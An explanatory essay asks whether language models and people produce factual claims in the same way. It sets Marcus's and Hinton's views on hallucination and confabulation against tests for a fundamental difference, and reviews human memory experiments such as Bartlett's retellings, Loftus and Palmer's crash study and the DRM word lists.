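# Do language models and people produce factual claims in the same way, and what would show a fundamental difference?

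## What is being compared when a person and a model each state a fact?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one small piece at a time. Someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened gets a date, as they might from a well-read friend, and either answer may be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the friend and the chatbot arrive at the date in the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they do not, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a 2024 Nobel laureate, thinks the two processes closely resemble each other.

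### Marcus's argument

People say untrue things for many different reasons, observes Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, a short explainer that he had posted by October 2024. They lie, they misremember, they fail to think through what they are saying, they are on drugs, they suffer from mental disorders. A language model has no intentions, ego or financial interests, so on Marcus's account it does not lie, and it has no emotional states to cloud its answers either. Its errors come from "a different underlying process", and he gives three reasons why that process regularly goes wrong:

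- Models do not know the difference between truth and falsehood.
- They have no reliable reasoning process to guarantee that their inferences are correct.
- They are incapable of checking their own work against the facts.

Marcus argues that a model's true and false statements come from the same process. The model statistically reconstructs which words are likely in a given context, and some of the results happen to be true. Even with perfect data, it would make some errors, because the process that lets it go beyond the sentences it was trained on also produces false ones.

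Gary Marcus's favourite example of a model's error is an answer a reader sent him in 2023, in which ChatGPT stated that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He has no such pet. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, an early 2024 post, Marcus suggests that the model's statistical reconstruction may have confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book titled *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus grants that people make mistakes, but says that they rarely make things up wholesale without meaning to, outside disorders such as schizophrenia. He adds that any given error can have many different underlying mechanisms, so a model that makes the same error as a forgetful person need not be doing what that person does.

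In May 2025, Marcus's *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* examined a second case, an AI-written biography of the American actor Harry Shearer. The biography correctly listed his work on *The Simpsons* and *This Is Spinal Tap*, but called him British and got the name of his Spinal Tap character wrong. Marcus compares the process to the party game Mad Libs, in which players fill in the blanks of a ready-made sentence. Words for entertainers often occur near "British", so the model puts "British" in the blank for nationality. He says a model has no database of records to consult and no world model, meaning an internal picture of things and how they behave. He considers it a fallacy to infer from human-sounding output that the computation behind it is human-like.

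### The reply that people make things up too

Hinton gave a full version of the reply on the podcast StarTalk (2026). He says that events change the strengths of connections between brain cells, and that remembering means using those connections to construct something plausible, since the brain holds nothing like a file in a cabinet. The construction is usually close to what happened if the event was a few hours ago. If it was several years ago, some details will be right and others wrong, and the person may be no more confident of the right ones.

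This is usually hard to catch because nobody has a record to compare the memory with, but in Hinton's example there was one. John Dean testified under oath in the Watergate affair about meetings in the Oval Office, without knowing that tapes of them existed. He placed people in meetings they had not attended and attributed statements to the wrong speakers, but conveyed the general truth about the cover-up. Hinton cites a study of the testimony by the psychologist Ulric Neisser and concludes that Dean was building accounts that seemed plausible to him given what he had lived through, not lying. According to Hinton, chatbots also don't store strings of words or particular events, but make up an account when asked and often get details wrong, "just like people". He prefers to call this confabulation (producing a false or ungrounded account without intending to deceive) rather than hallucination,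 the usual word, and sees it as a similarity between models and people.

Others have made the same reply using different comparisons. Beren's blog post *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model pressed for a fact it lacks makes up something plausible, as people do when they confabulate. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) compares models to patients who fill gaps in memory with invented stories. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students who guess at hard exam questions. The essay *A quick remark on so-called hallucinations in LLMs* goes furthest, claiming that making things up is also the natural mode of human speech, and that people tie what they say to outside events largely because they have to get along with one another.

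Hinton's evidence is uneven because Neisser's study concerns only people. For chatbots, Hinton relies on how neural networks store what they learn, and Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from the same mechanism.

### Three questions in one

Here, a factual claim is a statement that presents something as true and that someone could check. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" is a factual claim, and so is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1952", although it is false. "It is a handsome bridge" is not a factual claim, and neither is a sentence about the bridge in a novel, since it is not presented as true. The definition does not depend on what, if anything, the speaker believes or intends, because whether a model believes anything is part of the dispute.

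The quarrel over such claims runs together at least three questions.

1. Do people and models both make errors?
2. Do their errors have similar causes?
3. Do people and models have the same capacities?

Everyone in the dispute agrees that both people and models make factual errors. The remaining question about errors is how often each makes them, and models may make fewer. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the company that makes Claude, cited tests in which Claude models beat people on structured factual quizzes. He suspected that models hallucinate less often than people do, though in more surprising ways. If he is right, we know how reliable each is on a quiz but not why either makes errors, since a person and a model could be wrong equally often for unrelated reasons.

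The Dean and Henrietta cases address the question about causes. Whether a model's errors look like human errors is some evidence of whether they have similar causes, but it can mislead in either direction. The security writer Schneier defends the claim in the title of *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, but grants that some of the strangeness is more human than it looks. For example, a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer wildly, and survey researchers find the same with people.

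A person and a model can also be compared by capacity, which is what a system is able to do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it does on one occasion. Suppose two clerks give a caller the wrong train time because both read it from the same misprinted timetable. Their errors have the same cause, but only one clerk knows the line well enough to find the time odd and look again, so they differ in capacity. Philosophers and cognitive scientists make a related distinction between performance and competence. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that a model can pass a test by exploiting a shallow regularity in the questions, without the ability the test was meant to measure, and can also fail for reasons unrelated to that ability.

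Marcus's three reasons for the errors are mostly claims about capacity (models cannot tell true from false, reason reliably, or check), while Hinton's reply is about causes. Both could be partly right, because a person and a model might fill a gap in the same way even if only the person could notice the gap. Much also depends on what counts as the system, since a model on its own and a chatbot with a search engine may differ in whether they can check anything.

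### Two kinds of memory

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of particular events in a person's life, from semantic memory, general knowledge of facts that people usually hold without remembering when they learned them. For example, most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia don't remember when they learned it. If they also remember a quiz night on which they answered "Sydney", that is an episodic memory. *On possible cross-fertilization between AI and neuroscience* recounts that the psychologist Endel Tulving traced the idea of episodic memory to his own 1972 article, "Episodic and Semantic Memory".

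The distinction affects which comparisons are fair. Dean was reporting events he had lived through, so his errors were in episodic memory. The statement about Marcus's chicken looks like general knowledge about a public figure. Its nearest human counterpart would be someone's certainty that a particular actor is British. People also judge, with mixed success, where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring.

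### How a language model comes to state anything

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. Millière and Buckner explain that a unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. How the network processes an input depends on how its units are connected and on the weights.

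The network works on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05 (the figures are invented for illustration). The program picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it picks "Sydney", the network predicts the next token from text that includes "Sydney".

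Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the developers run the network over a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and have it predict each token from those before it. A standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. The resulting model is good at continuing text plausibly but bad at holding a conversation. In post-training, the developers train it further on example answers to sample requests, and then on people's rankings of its responses, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. A later section considers whether the prediction stage determines what a finished model can do.

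A trained model can draw on information in its weights, which hold whatever it has kept from training, and in its context, which is the text before it while it answers, including the user's question, any supplied documents and its own answer so far. A chatbot that gives a bridge's opening date from its weights is like a person answering from memory. With an encyclopedia article in its context, it is more like a person with the book open. A fair test therefore gives the source to both the person and the model, or to neither. Errors occur in both settings. Marcus cites a benchmark, from 2025 or shortly before, that supplied models with the news articles containing the answers to 60 questions; hallucination rates ranged from 15% to 60%, depending on the model. Hallucination here has roughly the sense given in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plausible but false statement from a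 language model, though many writers also use the word for statements that merely lack support.

### Three ways of being the same

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system means analysing it at three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies these levels to language models. The computational level is which problem a system solves, and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents and solves the problem. The implementation level is how this is physically realised, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates by contrasting code running on a laptop with a person sorting index cards by hand. Two systems can therefore share a task, a procedure or their physical parts.

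Long division shows the difference between a task, a procedure and the physical parts that carry it out. Ana and Ben each divide 1,421 by 7. Ana works digit by digit. She finds that 7 goes into 14 twice, into 2 no times and into 21 three times, which gives 203. Ben splits 1,421 into 1,400, which is 200 sevens, and 21, which is 3 sevens, and also gets 203. They do the same task by different procedures. A pocket computer that runs Ana's steps uses the same procedure as Ana but has different physical parts.

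Now suppose both wrongly write 23. Ana left out the zero, while Ben took 1,400 to be 20 sevens. Two different procedures gave the same wrong answer, which illustrates Marcus's point about method. Someone could find out which procedure was used by looking at the written working, or by setting a problem on which the two mistakes would give different answers. For example, 1,477 divided by 7 is 211, which has no zero for Ana to leave out, but Ben's mistake would give 31.

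Both sides agree that brains and computer chips are different physical things. At the level of the task, people and models look alike because both answer questions, although Marr's "why" also brings in whether either is trying to get the answer right. Most of the dispute is about the middle level, the procedure, which Marcus and Hinton describe in surprisingly similar words. Marcus accepts that networks do not literally store the texts they learn from. He says they break the texts into small distributed pieces and rebuild from those, sometimes so closely that they reproduce whole passages of newspaper articles. Hinton says that people and chatbots both construct their accounts from connection strengths. Both men describe a kind of reconstruction, but a shared description can be too coarse to show that two procedures are the same. Ana and Ben both "break the number into easier pieces", for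 example, but that doesn't show whether they divide in the same way. Anyone arguing for a fundamental difference must settle, among other things, how fine the description has to be, and the five tests in the next section are meant to make them do so.

The levels are not fully separate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between procedure and physical realisation. Hinton's talk of connection strengths is an example, since it describes both where a memory is and how remembering works. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that Marr's third level covers too much, and divides it into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions it has as a living organism, and its coupling with its surroundings. Under this division, a person who was in the crowd when the bridge opened and a model trained on reports of the day could follow the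 same procedure to give the date but still differ in how each is connected to the event.

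## What would an argument for a fundamental difference need to show?

Someone who watched the bridge open differs from a language model in countless ways, and most of them have nothing to do with how either comes to state the date. A fundamental difference, in the sense meant here, is a difference in kind, not degree, that follows from what people and models are and bears on how they produce factual claims. An argument for one has to pass five tests:

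1. It concerns a capacity that researchers can test, not just a mechanism or a training history.
2. People exercise that capacity when they state facts in ordinary life, not only at their best.
3. Models lack the capacity under matched conditions, and do not merely fail to show it.
4. The lack follows from what models are, not from their size, their version or a choice that developers made in training.
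5. The difference is one of kind, and it bears on producing factual claims.

These tests combine advice on method from linguistics, the study of infants and animals, and the philosophy of AI. They are not a published standard, and someone else could reasonably divide the requirements into different tests. An argument that fails one of them may still point to a real and sometimes important difference. A later section applies the tests to the strongest arguments, including the "seven fault lines" paper and Hullman's criticism of it.

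### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction with everyday cases. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the right form. Speakers also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. But when they can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

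The definition needs adjusting because whether a language model "knows" anything is part of the dispute. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

A student can pass an exam without the competence it tests, by cheating, or fail despite having that competence, by panicking. Researchers who study people allow for both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models almost always allow only for the first, so they question a model's successes but take its failures at face value. That habit is especially risky in an argument for a fundamental difference, which usually rests on failures.

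### A capacity that researchers can test

Many arguments for a difference start from how models work or where they came from, for example that they compute word probabilities, learned from text, and have no bodies. These facts don't establish what a model is unable to do. Millière and Buckner call one inference of this kind the "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude from a model's training to predict tokens that predicting tokens is all it does.

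A related mistake is to treat any departure from the human method as proof of incompetence, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. In their example, a system that looks up sums in a memorised table isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle a sum missing from the table, but a network that has learned a general method is competent, even if no human adds that way. The mechanism matters because it determines how the system will cope with new cases.

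An argument can also fail the first test by making the difference true by definition. If someone defines remembering as something that only a living brain does, then models cannot remember, and no experiment could show otherwise. As Millière and Rathkopf put it, the impossibility has become logical instead of empirical. To pass the test, the arguer has to describe the capacity so that experiments could show either that models have it or that they lack it.

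Two of Marcus's three reasons differ in how close they are to being testable. "Models cannot check their own work against the facts" is nearly ready to test, by giving a model its own answer and a reliable source and seeing whether it finds the mistake. "Models do not know the difference between truth and falsehood" needs to be made more specific first. It might mean that models can't sort true statements from false ones, that they can but this has no effect on what they state, or that the difference doesn't matter to them. Each version would need a different experiment, and it isn't obvious what experiment would suit the last.

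### People as they ordinarily are

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) describes a bias called anthropofabulation, which combines a human-centred definition of some capacity with an exaggerated idea of how well people exercise it. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural tradition, which lead people to believe that they weigh evidence dispassionately and have direct access to their own reasons.

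Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people do not always know the grounds for what they say. The experimenter asks someone to choose between options, distracts them, and then hands them an option they did not choose. When asked to explain the choice, most people readily give plausible reasons, often without noticing the switch. An argument for a fundamental difference therefore cannot assume that only models make up their grounds.

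Buckner also warns against the words "real" and "genuine". Some critics have argued that neural networks do not "really" learn because real learning means being able to use formal definitions to prove what one has learned, as a mathematics student does. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. Critics can also raise the standard whenever a system meets it.

For factual claims, the natural human comparison is someone answering a question over dinner, not a professional fact-checker. The argument doesn't require people to use the capacity every time they speak. But if they use it only when a lot is at stake, the arguer has found a difference in what people can do but hasn't shown that it affects how they usually come to state a fact.

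Choice blindness concerns people's explanations of their own choices, not their factual claims about things like bridges or capitals, and Buckner deliberately leaves language aside to concentrate on image recognition and games. This evidence is a good reason to measure how people produce factual claims, but it doesn't include such a measurement.

### Matched conditions

Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Firestone describes how psychologists tested for this knowledge without relying on the babies' motor skills. They showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised, so their poor motor control had been hiding what they knew.

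Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence of a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

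Firestone draws three methods for comparing people and machines from research on image recognition:

- **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network misidentify it. When researchers had to fool networks that saw through a model of the human retina, the changes they needed fooled people too, at least at a glance.
- **Limit humans like machines.** Networks had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". They had no way to answer "none of these". People who also had to choose from a list of the network's labels agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
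- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually instead, but only on patches chosen to suit people. On patches chosen to suit the networks, they collapsed in the same way.

Researchers have also compared language models with people under unequal conditions. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' context, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

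The amount of processing a model does before answering can also change its answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars and needing larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing, it preferred "jars". After more rounds, with the same weights and the same sentence, it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

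A comparison of how people and models produce factual claims should give both equal access to sources, comparable time, and the same freedom to answer "I don't know". If people may leave an answer blank but the model is told to name somebody, a difference in how often they guess may reflect only the instructions.

A model's defenders could excuse any failure by finding an obstacle. This problem arises in a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models did well on these, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also required counting letter positions, which models at the time did badly without a tool for running code. This leaves open whether the counting was an obstacle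 or part of the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is a mere obstacle if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. This rule is reasonable, but behaviour alone may not show where the cause lies, so they recommend looking inside the model.

No experiment can rule out every possible obstacle, but researchers can exclude the likely ones. Firestone describes a case where they did, in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Low visual acuity, a restricted list of answers and pictures tailored to people could not explain the gap. These were image networks from around 2018, so the finding doesn't carry over to language models, but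 it shows the kind of evidence that would pass the third test.

### What follows from being a language model

A gap can remain after careful matching and still be an accident of how the system was built. People shown a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin see a cat, but many image networks answered "elephant". Some researchers took this as a deep difference between artificial and biological vision. Firestone relates that Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the object. Those networks classified objects by shape, which showed that the preference for texture had come from the training pictures.

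Mathematical limits on computation are a better candidate for something models lack because of what they are. Most language models use a network design called the transformer, and Millière and Buckner note that researchers can prove limits on what transformers compute. For example, a transformer that has to answer at once cannot solve many problems that require a long sequence of steps. Training won't remove this limit, because it holds whatever the weights are. But Millière and Rathkopf add that a transformer gains computational power with each intermediate step it writes out before answering, so the same model may escape the limit if it can write out steps first. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore has to specify whether they mean a model that must answer immediately or one that can write out intermediate steps.

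Someone arguing for a fundamental difference also needs to explain why models lack the capacity. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that only humans can reason about relations between relations, as when a child sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Their explanation was that only humans can reinterpret what they perceive in terms of such higher-order relations. In a commentary printed with the article, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that this just describes the gap again, without explaining why other animals couldn't have the ability. Similarly, saying that models make things up because they lack "grounding" explains little unless one can say what grounding is and what about a model prevents it.

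One could object that the fourth test is too strict. Penn and colleagues accept that all biological differences are a matter of degree, and that living species seem sharply divided largely because the intermediate forms have died out. A reply to them, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent gap between human and animal minds to the extinction of all our closest relatives. Yet the gap between people and chimpanzees matters a great deal, regardless of what some extinct hominid could do. Likewise, if people have a capacity that every existing model lacks, it may not matter whether some other model could have it.

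For many purposes, a difference that holds for all existing models is enough. A doctor deciding today whether to trust a chatbot about drug interactions needs to know how existing models behave. But such a difference isn't enough to conclude that no improvement in models would help, or that a model's factual claims can never be the same sort of thing as a person's, because those conclusions also cover models that nobody has built yet. The comparison with extinct hominids also fails here, since the hominids aren't coming back, while developers keep releasing new models. Even for animals, Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that the right early experiences might bring out more advanced relational thought than anyone has yet seen.

 

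This defence of the fourth test is sound, but no difference could pass the test if "models" covers anything that developers might one day build. Someone arguing for a fundamental difference therefore has to define the class of models in advance, for instance as networks that learn from text and answer by choosing probable tokens, and then show that any such network must lack the feature in question.

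### Degree and kind

Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, though great, was "one of degree and not of kind". Penn and colleagues called this a mistake. In another of the printed commentaries, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt complained that they had never said what "kind" meant, and revived four senses that the philosopher Mortimer Adler had distinguished in 1968:

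- **A difference of degree:** one thing has more of something than another, and intermediate cases connect them.
- **An apparent difference in kind:** the gap looks absolute, but only because the intermediate cases are missing.
- **A superficial difference in kind:** something underneath changes gradually until it crosses a threshold and a new property appears, as when cooling turns water into ice.
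- **A radical difference in kind:** one thing has a wholly new factor, such as the vital principle that some people believed living things to contain.

Burghardt, who sides with Darwin, thinks Penn and colleagues had a superficial difference in mind. A superficial difference is still real, like the difference between ice and liquid water. A similar difference between people and models would satisfy the fifth test, but a gap that would steadily close with more data or a larger network would not.

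Two systems can also differ in degree under one description and in kind under another. Wasserman thought Penn and colleagues were inconsistent in claiming that human and animal abilities differ in kind while explaining this by a difference in degree. They replied that the first claim was about what minds can do and the second was about how minds represent things, which are separate levels of analysis. *Darwin and the golden rule* (2022) proposes settling such questions by looking for mechanisms with emergent properties, such as recursive thinking, which it says only humans have. This fits the water-and-ice case well, since anyone arguing for a fundamental difference would have to identify both the new ability and what produces it.

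A clear difference in kind may still be irrelevant to how models and people produce factual claims. For example, developers can copy a model exactly, which nobody can do with a person, but that alone doesn't affect how either one arrives at the date a bridge opened.

### An example: invented citations

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for research on sleep and memory, and it gives the author, title, journal and year of an article that doesn't exist. Someone concludes that models differ fundamentally from people because only models invent citations.

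As it stands, this describes a behaviour, so it fails the first test, but it is easy to fix. Perhaps people can tell a reference they have come across from one they have just made up, and models can't. Researchers could test that by giving people and models a mixture of both kinds of reference.

For the second test, we need to know how people cite from memory. Authors usually copy references from a file or a database, so the accuracy of a published bibliography is little evidence of how well they remember the sources. If someone asked them in conversation who first showed something, they might give the wrong year or credit the wrong colleague. They might still never invent a whole article, but showing that would require evidence other than published bibliographies.

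The comparison also fails the third test, because the person has a library and the model does not. A fair comparison would give a library to both or neither, and would let both offer three references when asked for five.

If models kept inventing articles under those conditions, the cause might still be training that favoured complete-looking answers over blanks. A single model of the same general design that reliably left blanks would show that being a language model doesn't by itself lead to inventing articles. So the argument also fails the fourth test, at least until someone explains why no such model is possible.

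The result on the fifth test is mixed. The argument is relevant because citing a work implies that it exists, which is a factual claim. But if people sometimes invent references too, and models just do it more often, the difference is one of degree.

The repaired version deserves serious consideration. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to distinguish what one has perceived or been told from what one has produced oneself. Whether models have anything like this ability is a much better question than whether they invent citations.

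### The burden on the other side

People who argue that models and humans are alike also have a burden of proof, because making the same kind of error or succeeding at the same task does not establish that the two share a capacity.

Penn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fagot and colleagues taught two baboons and two people to match sets of pictures. If the 16 pictures in a sample set were identical, the subjects had to pick another set of identical pictures, and if they were different, another set of different ones. Both species learned the task and applied it to new pictures. The experimenters then cut the sample set to two pictures. The people performed much as before. The baboons did as well as ever when the two pictures were the same, but performed at chance when they were different.

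The baboons had probably been judging how much variety each set contained. Sixteen different pictures contain a lot of variety, but two contain very little, which is hard to tell from none. The people seem to have used a categorical distinction between "same" and "different". The experiment was small, with only two subjects of each species, but it shows how changing the task can distinguish two procedures that had produced the same answers.

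Sometimes one has to change the suspected cause to test it. In another commentary, the psychologist Allen Gardner describes Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo who answered sums by picking numbered cards. Her keeper believed that she read his mind. When the psychologist Karl Marbe had him think of wrong answers, Basso picked those. Further tests showed that she was choosing whichever card the keeper unknowingly looked at.

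An argument that people and models produce factual claims in the same way needs evidence that their errors follow similar patterns, so that the same changes in a task help or hurt both, and that similar causes produce those errors. In John Dean's case, the tapes showed that he was right about the cover-up and wrong about who said what. For his case to support a conclusion about chatbots, Hinton would have to show that chatbots make the same kinds of errors for the same reasons.

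## How do people produce a factual claim from memory?

John Dean's testimony is a single case, and no experimenter controlled what he saw or how the senators questioned him. Psychologists have produced similar errors in the laboratory for more than a century. Their experiments show in fair detail how a person gets from a question to a factual claim, and where errors can arise along the way.

### From a question to a statement

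Suppose someone asks Maria when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The question is a cue that brings a few things to mind, such as a photograph of the half-built arch and a vague link with the Great Depression. The date isn't among them, so she tries to work it out. She knows the Depression began in 1929, and "1932" sounds right. She checks it against her grandmother's story of walking across the new bridge as a girl. Then she decides whether to say "1932", "some time in the thirties" or "I don't know".

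On a common view, which Ball (2014) adopts, a memory trace is a bundle of features, and a cue can activate some of them more than others. This would explain why Maria can remember the photograph without the date. She also has some control over the process. *Source constrained recall* (Halamish, 2012) distinguishes front-end control, before anything has come to mind, from back-end control, where people screen out false memories. Maria uses the first if she deliberately thinks back to a museum visit, and the second if she rejects a date that doesn't fit.

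People fill some of the gaps in their memory before anyone asks them a question. *State-Dependent Memory*, a review of memory research, reports that people retain very little word for word. Even while taking something in, they leave parts out and add others by inference, often without noticing. When they remember it, they construct it again from what they kept and what they know about the world.

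### Retelling a strange story

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this view of memory famous with *Remembering* (1932), based on experiments he had begun before the First World War. According to Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), Bartlett gave students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". In the tale, two young men go out to hunt seals and meet a war party in a canoe. One makes excuses and goes home. The other joins the fight, hears that he has been hit, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

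The participants read the story twice and wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later. They rewrote it from memory at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Their versions became shorter and more ordinary. Canoes often turned into boats, and hunting seals turned into fishing. Several people explained the "something black" as the man's breath, and at least one made it his soul. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to understand. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces a version written after 20 hours, in which a cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts, although in the original the ghosts are on the young man's own side.

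Bartlett argued that people change new material to fit a schema, an active organisation of their past experience. The largest changes came in the first retelling, which set the pattern for the later ones.

Bartlett published sample retellings but no totals, and for decades nobody managed to replicate his experiment. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and, for those they could still reach, six months. The participants forgot much of the story, and the longer the delay, the larger the share of their accounts that was distorted. Retelling alone doesn't have this effect. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, found that people tested repeatedly at short intervals recalled more each time, even of this story, while people tested at long intervals forgot.

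### One verb in a question

Bartlett chose a story that his readers were likely to find baffling, but people also alter material they understand, such as a car crash. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. They asked nine students how fast the cars had been going when they "hit" each other, and asked the rest the same question with one of four other verbs. Estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The actual speed made much less difference. The average estimate was 37.7 for a crash at 20 miles per hour and 36.1 for one of the two crashes at 40.

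Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 might have chosen the higher number after reading "smashed". Or the verb might have changed how the student remembered the accident, in which case other remembered details should change too. To test this, they showed 150 students a film of another crash. They asked 50 about the speed using "smashed", 50 using "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, all the students answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?" The film had shown none. In the "smashed" group, 16 students said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

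Higher speed estimates explain only part of this. Among students who had given similar estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely, on average, to report glass. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see of an event merges over time with what they learn about it afterwards, until people can't tell which source a detail came from.

The experiment doesn't prove that the memory of the film had changed. A student who remembered nothing about glass could have remembered the word "smashed" and inferred that there was broken glass. In either case, the student makes a false factual claim because of one word in a question. Most students in the "smashed" group, 34 of 50, still answered correctly.

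### Remembering a word that was never on the list

The best-known laboratory method for producing false memories uses lists of words. In 1959 James Deese noticed that people who heard "thread, pin, eye, sewing" and so on often recalled "needle", which was not on the list. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, developed this into a test of recall and recognition. Their first experiment used six lists of 12 words, each related to a theme word, such as "sleep" or "chair", that was left off the list. After each list, 36 students wrote down the words they remembered and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing theme word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list.

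The students then rated words by how sure they were of having heard them.

| Type of word | Judged "probably" or "surely" on the list | Judged "surely" on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | 86% | 75% |
| Missing theme word | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not heard | 21% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated, not heard | 2% | close to 0% |

In a second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, false recall of the theme word rose to 55%. Roediger and McDermott also asked the students whether they remembered hearing each word they recognised (for instance, how the speaker's voice had sounded) or just knew that it had been on the list. When students had already tried to recall a list, they later identified its theme word as one they had heard 81% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they said they remembered hearing it.

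The usual explanation is that hearing "bed", "rest" and "awake" activates "sleep" by association, and the person later fails to notice that this word came from their own mind, which is a failure of reality monitoring. Deese's results support the role of association. The more readily a list's words made other people think of the theme word in a free-association test, the more often the list produced the error, with a correlation of 0.87. Some lists, including one built around "butterfly", never produced it. For their first experiment, Roediger and McDermott chose lists that had often produced the error in Deese's study, so the 40% is not a typical error rate for memory.

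The review *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reports that warning people about the missing word before they study the list reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that false recall tends to hold steady or even increase over time, while recall of the listed words declines. Researchers have since given word lists to language models, and a later section compares the results.

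### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) describes a framework in which people have to work out the source of a memory from the features of what comes to mind, because the memory carries no label such as "heard this on the radio" or "made this up". Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort of imagining them. If Maria remembers locking the door, along with the cold key and a neighbour walking past, she will probably conclude that she did lock it. If she remembers only telling herself not to forget, she may go back and check.

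Most of these judgments are quick. When it matters, people can take more time, search for other memories that support or contradict the first, and ask whether the memory is plausible. Someone with a vivid memory of a conversation might conclude that they imagined it, since they know they have never met the other person.

Because the features are only clues, even a careful judgment can be wrong. The memory of a vivid daydream can resemble the memory of something seen, and a remark heard during a busy meeting may leave almost no memory of who made it. The word lists probably cause errors in the same way. A student who thinks of "sleep" while a voice reads out "bed" and "rest" may later recall the thought together with the voice.

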